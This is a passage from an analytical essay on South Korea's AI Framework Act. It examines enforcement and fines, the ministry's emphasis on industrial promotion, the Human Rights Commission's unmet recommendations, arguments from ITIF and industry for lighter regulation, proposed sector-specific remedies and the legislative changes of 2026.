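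From 28 February 2027, public bodies that use AI will face a stricter rule, as a separate law on the use of AI and data in administration will require them to carry out impact assessments. That law will probably cover the public institution in Chang's hiring example, but not a private hospital.

### From violation to fine

Suppose KT supplies a high-impact system without any plan for managing its risks. If a patient or someone else reports this, or the ministry suspects it, the ministry can demand documents or send officials to investigate. If they confirm the violation, the ministry can order KT to stop or correct it. The ministry can fine KT only if it disobeys that order, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about 20,000 US dollars.

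The joint report says that operators pay fines only for failing to comply with such orders. That is right for this case, but Article 43 also allows fines on two other grounds, which Chambers and Partners' *A New Era for AI* sets out: failing to give advance notice of high-impact or generative AI, and failing to appoint a representative in Korea. The duty to appoint a representative applies to large foreign companies, for example those with at least a million daily users in the country.

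| Breach | What the ministry can do first |
|---|---|
| No advance notice of high-impact or generative AI | Fine |
| No representative in Korea | Fine |
| No label on generated content, deepfakes included | Corrective order |
| Neglect of the safety duties for very large systems | Corrective order |
| Neglect of risk management, explanation, user protection, oversight or records for high-impact AI | Corrective order |
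| No attempt at an impact assessment | Nothing |

The critics' point still holds after the correction, because a company that neglects any of the duties that matter most to patients and applicants faces a fine only if it then disobeys an order to comply. It can neglect those duties until the ministry catches it, then comply and pay nothing. The fines that need no prior order are for formalities that are easy to check.

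The EU's penalties are much higher. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, a law firm's copy of the EU AI Act's penalty chapter, gives a maximum of 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices. Korea's Act bans no AI practices, so the fairer comparison is with the EU maximum for breaking the high-risk rules, which is 15 million euros or 3% of turnover. That is still several hundred times the Korean maximum, which does not rise with a company's size.

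A corrective order can harm a company more than the fine, since the ministry may make it stop providing a product. But the fine is the penalty for disobeying the order, and a large company might find it cheaper to pay 30 million won than to obey.

Even this system is mostly on hold for now. In April 2025 the legislator Hwang Jung-a proposed delaying enforcement of the Act by three years, but the bill failed to win support in committee. The Ministry of Science and ICT instead chose a grace period of at least one year on fines. When the Act took effect, the ministry said it would also limit investigations to exceptional cases. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* lists these as deaths, human rights violations and damage to the nation.

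The grace period is still in effect in December 2026. Companies already owe all the duties, but the ministry is largely not enforcing them until 22 January 2027 at the earliest. It promised a grace period of "at least" a year, without a final date.

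## Industrial promotion and the ministry in charge

Chang traces the Act's gaps to the ministry that drafted much of it and now applies it. Chang told Kim that the ministry puts promotion ahead of regulation because its main job is promoting advanced technology. Chang told Heinrich Böll Stiftung that the ministry also runs the presidential council on AI strategy "almost entirely". About 80% of the council's members were men, few members represented citizens or workers, and agencies such as the Fair Trade Commission had little part in it.

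The ministry hardly disputes the first point. Its press release of 22 January 2026, which Park quotes, again put industry promotion first.

The claim about the council is weaker. In its action plan, the council criticised the Act's regulatory provisions as unclear, unfair and hard to enforce, and told the ministry to amend them. It had also considered delaying the Act. If the ministry ran the council, it would be unlikely to allow such criticism of its own law. But the council was worried largely about burdens on developers, so its criticism doesn't show that citizens had much of a voice there.

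### Counting the articles

The table uses Park's grouping of the Act's 43 articles by function, but lists the articles on ethics and voluntary measures separately because ITIF classes them as "soft law".

| Function | Articles | Number |
|---|---|---|
| General provisions | 1–5 | 5 |
| Policy bodies and administration | 6–12, 39, 41, 42 | 10 |
| Promotion of AI and its industry | 13–26, 37, 38 | 16 |
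| Ethics and voluntary measures | 27–30 | 4 |
| Duties on operators and their enforcement | 31–36, 40, 43 | 8 |

Twice as many articles promote AI as impose or enforce duties. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that Korean lawmakers describe 80–90% of the Act as promotion. That figure is correct only if everything outside the last row counts as promotion, including the definitions. Park classifies 37% of the Act as promotion.

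The count is consistent with Chang's charge but is weak evidence for it. A government needs a legal basis to fund an industry, whatever its position on rights, and ITIF says Korea was the first country to combine strategy, promotion and regulation in one statute. Any such law will look lopsided beside a purely regulatory one. The weakness of the eight articles in the last row supports Chang's charge better than the length of the list above them.

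### The 19 bills

Chang suspects that companies were also involved in the 19 similar bills. Chang told Kim that industry had done the same in the previous Assembly with the Insurance Business Act, when members of the responsible committee introduced several bills that differed in one or two clauses. Chang calls this a lobbying strategy, with a plan B and a plan C ready in case the first version failed.

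That parallel is Chang's only evidence. Chang doesn't name a company that supplied a draft or a legislator who accepted one. The bans and the right to refuse in two of the bills also count against the claim, since companies had no reason to want either.

The bills' shared wording may well have come from a common author, but Park's history of the Act suggests that the ministry is a likelier candidate than the companies. The ministry had one of its agencies draft an AI law, and legislators then introduced eleven bills in the 2020–2024 Assembly. Park adds that Korean ministries often leave it to legislators to introduce bills, because this avoids the public notice and regulatory impact assessment that a government bill requires. Members of the science and ICT committee wanted to be first with an AI law and worked closely with the ministry.

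The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and other American companies, lobbied the government with written recommendations in 2021 and 2025. Park says the government considered the American companies' views carefully because of South Korea's alliance with the United States and possible trade disputes. But the recommendations were open submissions, much like those of Chang's institute, and don't show that companies wrote the bills.

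### Park's rival account

Park agrees that the ministry put speed before quality, but attributes this to a different motive. The government formed the ministry by merging a science ministry with the former Ministry of Information and Communication, which began as a postal agency and later regulated telephone companies, internet providers and online platforms. AI policy went to the part of the new ministry that came from this regulator. Park thinks the ministry wanted a general AI law because such a law would extend the ministry's authority into every industry while other ministries were competing for the same authority. Park also allows for a less selfish motive, since the Korean public and media tend to condemn a government that has no punitive law in place when an accident happens.

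Park gives the activist groups much more credit than Chang does. The groups' opposition, together with the Human Rights Commission's, held up the earlier bill. Ministry officials implied informally that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promotion, and that they included regulatory duties because they had to win over activist groups and progressive lawmakers. The ministry therefore combined industrial promotion and regulation in a single bill.

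Chang told Kim that the groups could not match the lobbying power they faced. I think each account is right about a different stage. The groups could help block a bill, so the ministry had to make some concessions, but they could not decide how strong the duties would be. Once the Act had passed, the ministry could write the detailed rules without another vote in the Assembly, so the groups had nothing left to block.

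Park's theory is less convincing for this later stage, because a ministry that wants more power doesn't normally exempt hospitals and employers from its own law. Park attributes the change to a worldwide shift towards lighter regulation and the ministry's fear of burdening every industry. This explanation is close to Chang's view that the ministry gives priority to industry.

### The Human Rights Commission

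The Human Rights Commission was the one state body that regularly sided with the critics. It issued a recommendation in August 2023 and an assessment tool in May 2024, and in September 2025 it warned against postponing the Act's duties.

Chang told Heinrich Böll Stiftung that the Commission's views "were not reflected in the process at all". This is too strong for the Act itself, since the Assembly dropped "permit first, regulate later" and included a weak form of the impact assessments the Commission had requested. It is more accurate for the rules that followed. The ministry assigned the impact assessment guideline to its own research agency and plans to revise it to match the EU's template once that is published, although a Korean tool already existed.

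The Commission issued its opinion on the draft decree on 21 December 2025, one day before the comment period closed. Eight days later, 15 organisations, including Chang's institute, published a joint statement, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*, which lists the Commission's eight points. The ministry's final rules fell short on at least four of them.

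| What the Commission asked for | What the final rules provide |
|---|---|
| Specify the high-impact areas, and include emotion recognition at work and school | No new areas |
| Protect affected persons through operators' duties | Advice in a guideline |
| Apply the safety duties from 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Keep documents for ten years | Five years |

The outcome of the other points is less clear. The Commission wanted the presidential council to review exemptions for defense and security, which the draft left to the intelligence service, the defense minister and the police. It also asked for a new impact assessment before any major change to a system's functions, binding duties to cooperate, and an end to exceptions from investigation that had no basis in the Act. Finally, it wanted human rights experts to sit on the council and help write the guidelines.

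The ministry had only a month between the opinion and the final decree, which may excuse it for not redesigning the operators' duties. But the computing threshold and the retention period were each a single number, and changing them would have taken very little work.

The Commission's support for the critics is not entirely independent. Park says the Commission largely echoed the activist groups, and Chang's institute had contributed to its 2022 guidelines. Still, protecting human rights is the Commission's job, and most of its requests were specific enough for the ministry to answer one by one.

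### The case for less regulation

ITIF thinks the Act gets strategy and promotion broadly right but would cut back the duties it imposes. ITIF's best argument is that Articles 33 to 35 make companies write plans and keep documents without testing whether their systems work, so a company could have complete documents for a diagnostic tool that regularly misses tumours. ITIF proposes that each ministry set measurable targets for AI in its own field and that a national standards institute design the tests.

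ITIF would also remove compulsory labels on AI-generated content. It argues that the labels are easy to defeat and do nothing about the harm a deepfake causes, so the state should encourage voluntary standards and pass narrow laws against particular abuses. The AI safety institute would test systems already in use and publish the results, instead of using a computing threshold. ITIF accepts penalties in principle and would raise them for systemic or repeated breaches.

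Korean companies are more divided. Park describes large internet platforms such as Naver and Kakao as ambivalent because they like the support but worry about the duties. Start-ups have a stronger complaint, since they face the same rules without a legal department. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, which Seungmin Helen Lee cites, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. Seven months later, Edaily (2026), in *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, reported that industry was still unsure what counts as high-impact. Even a small company that the rules don't cover may have to pay for legal advice to find that out.

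Some in industry also argue that transparency makes AI less accurate. Chang recalls a Google representative telling a conference in Seoul in 2019 that anyone who wanted accurate cancer diagnosis tools had to give up transparency. If that were always true, a strict duty to explain could lead to deaths. But the Act requires explanations only as far as they are technically feasible, so it doesn't force a company to replace an accurate model with a less accurate one.

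ITIF is right that documents are a poor substitute for tests. But a hiring system can pass a test of average accuracy and still wrongly reject someone, who then needs a reason and a way to object. Regulators also need records when something goes wrong, as the Lee Luda case showed. The cost argument is weaker now that the ministry has suspended fines and says few systems currently count as high-impact, though companies can still fairly complain about uncertainty.

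### Chang's remedies

Chang wants the government to treat AI policy as social policy and not only as industrial policy. Chang's main example is care robots. Older people who can no longer manage with care at home often move into nursing facilities, which cost the state more. The government's AI action plan therefore proposes putting AI care robots in homes, which would also help the robotics industry. Chang objects that the planners largely did not consider whether robots improve care. The Ministry of Health and Welfare commented on the plan, but Chang says such consultation is often a formality.

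The robots are already common. Kim cites the maker of Hyodol, a care robot with the persona of a seven-year-old grandchild, as saying it had supplied 5,800 of them to 118 local governments by October 2022. An official who worked on one local programme told Chang that the robots would not understand the strong dialects of elderly people in the countryside, but that officials could not criticise the programme publicly. The dialect problem is one official's prediction, and Chang offers no evidence that the robots make care worse. Chang complains that nobody has properly studied the long-term effects, and that better conditions for human care workers are no longer discussed.

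Chang's second remedy is special laws for health and labour, which would give the ministries that know those fields the power to act. The model is the EU's platform work directive. According to Chang, the International Labour Organization (ILO) found that the EU's general data protection law works poorly in employment because data regulators don't understand workplaces well enough. The ILO has proposed extending the platform rules to all workers.

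Unions could start bargaining before any such law exists. Chang advises call center workers to negotiate over whether AI may learn from their conversations, and says some American unions have won agreements that employers won't use the conversations to assess individuals.

Chang also wants companies to respond to the findings of impact assessments. The role Chang seeks for the Human Rights Commission in these assessments has a precedent that needed no new legislation. Under President Moon Jae-in, the Commission persuaded the government to include human rights in its performance reviews of public institutions, and state-owned companies began to apply the standard. Involving affected people is harder. Job applicants, for example, rarely have an organisation of their own, and Chang doesn't say who would speak for them. Independent research could help, but Chang says in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's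 *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 3)* that research funding overwhelmingly favours industrial promotion.

ITIF and Park also want to move rules to sector ministries, though ITIF wants performance targets and Chang wants rights. The change might not remove the bias towards industry. When workers at Hyundai raised concerns in early 2026 about the company's plan to bring humanoid robots into its factories, President Lee Jae Myung publicly criticised their union. Chang gives this as an example of labour's exclusion from AI policy. The president's criticism also suggests that the priority given to industry comes from above the science ministry, and that a labour ministry under him would face similar pressure.

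### Changes in 2026

Most of what became law in 2026 moved away from Chang's position. The Assembly had passed a first set of amendments to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act was even in force. Those on the presidential council and support for specialists took effect on 22 January 2026, and the rest on 21 July. Shin & Kim describe the July changes:

- Public bodies must give priority to AI products when they buy goods and services.
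- The government can use a state venture fund to support AI start-ups.
- Universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with state support.
- The state can help people who have difficulty using AI with the cost.

Under the draft decree of May 2026, an industry association would confirm which products qualify for the buying preference. The amendments also require the government to let "AI-vulnerable" groups take part in making policy. This resembles one of Chang's demands, except that the Act defines these groups by their difficulty in using AI. The draft decree counts job seekers among them because they may not be able to afford advanced AI services, and does not address the risk that an AI system will reject their applications.

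In late March, environmental, women's and digital rights groups formed AI Civil Action, a coalition that has focused on the Act. The coalition broadened support for Chang's position, but in its first legislative campaign it failed to stop a special law on data centers. The Assembly's science and ICT committee approved the bill without consulting the committees responsible for the environment. Chang says the coalition learned of the bill only after the committee vote, and the full Assembly passed it within days. The Environment Ministry had submitted an opinion, which Chang again considers a formality.

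Besides that summer's amendment bill on AI that manages workers, Ahn describes two that would increase protection. One would add children and teenagers to the vulnerable groups, and the other would make companies limit in advance what AI agents are allowed to do. A third bill would make a concession to industry by exempting simple edits, such as colour correction, from the labelling rules, though this would take little away from the patients and job applicants Chang is most concerned about.

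On 6 November, the presidential council adopted a framework for future AI legislation. Park Jong-jin (박, 2026) reports in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* that legislators had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. Ministries are to consider amending the Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones. The framework also calls for predictable rules for companies and an immediate response when AI causes harm. Kim Dong-won (김, 2026) explains in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that defense and security are the exception.

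The planned defense law meets part of the joint report's demand. For health and labour, the framework makes Chang's proposed special laws less likely, but ministries could add many of the same rights to existing medical and employment laws. The bill on AI that manages workers fits the new approach because it only extends the Act's high-impact list. Cha Ji-ho's bill on people's rights over AI decisions conflicts with that approach because it would create a new statute.
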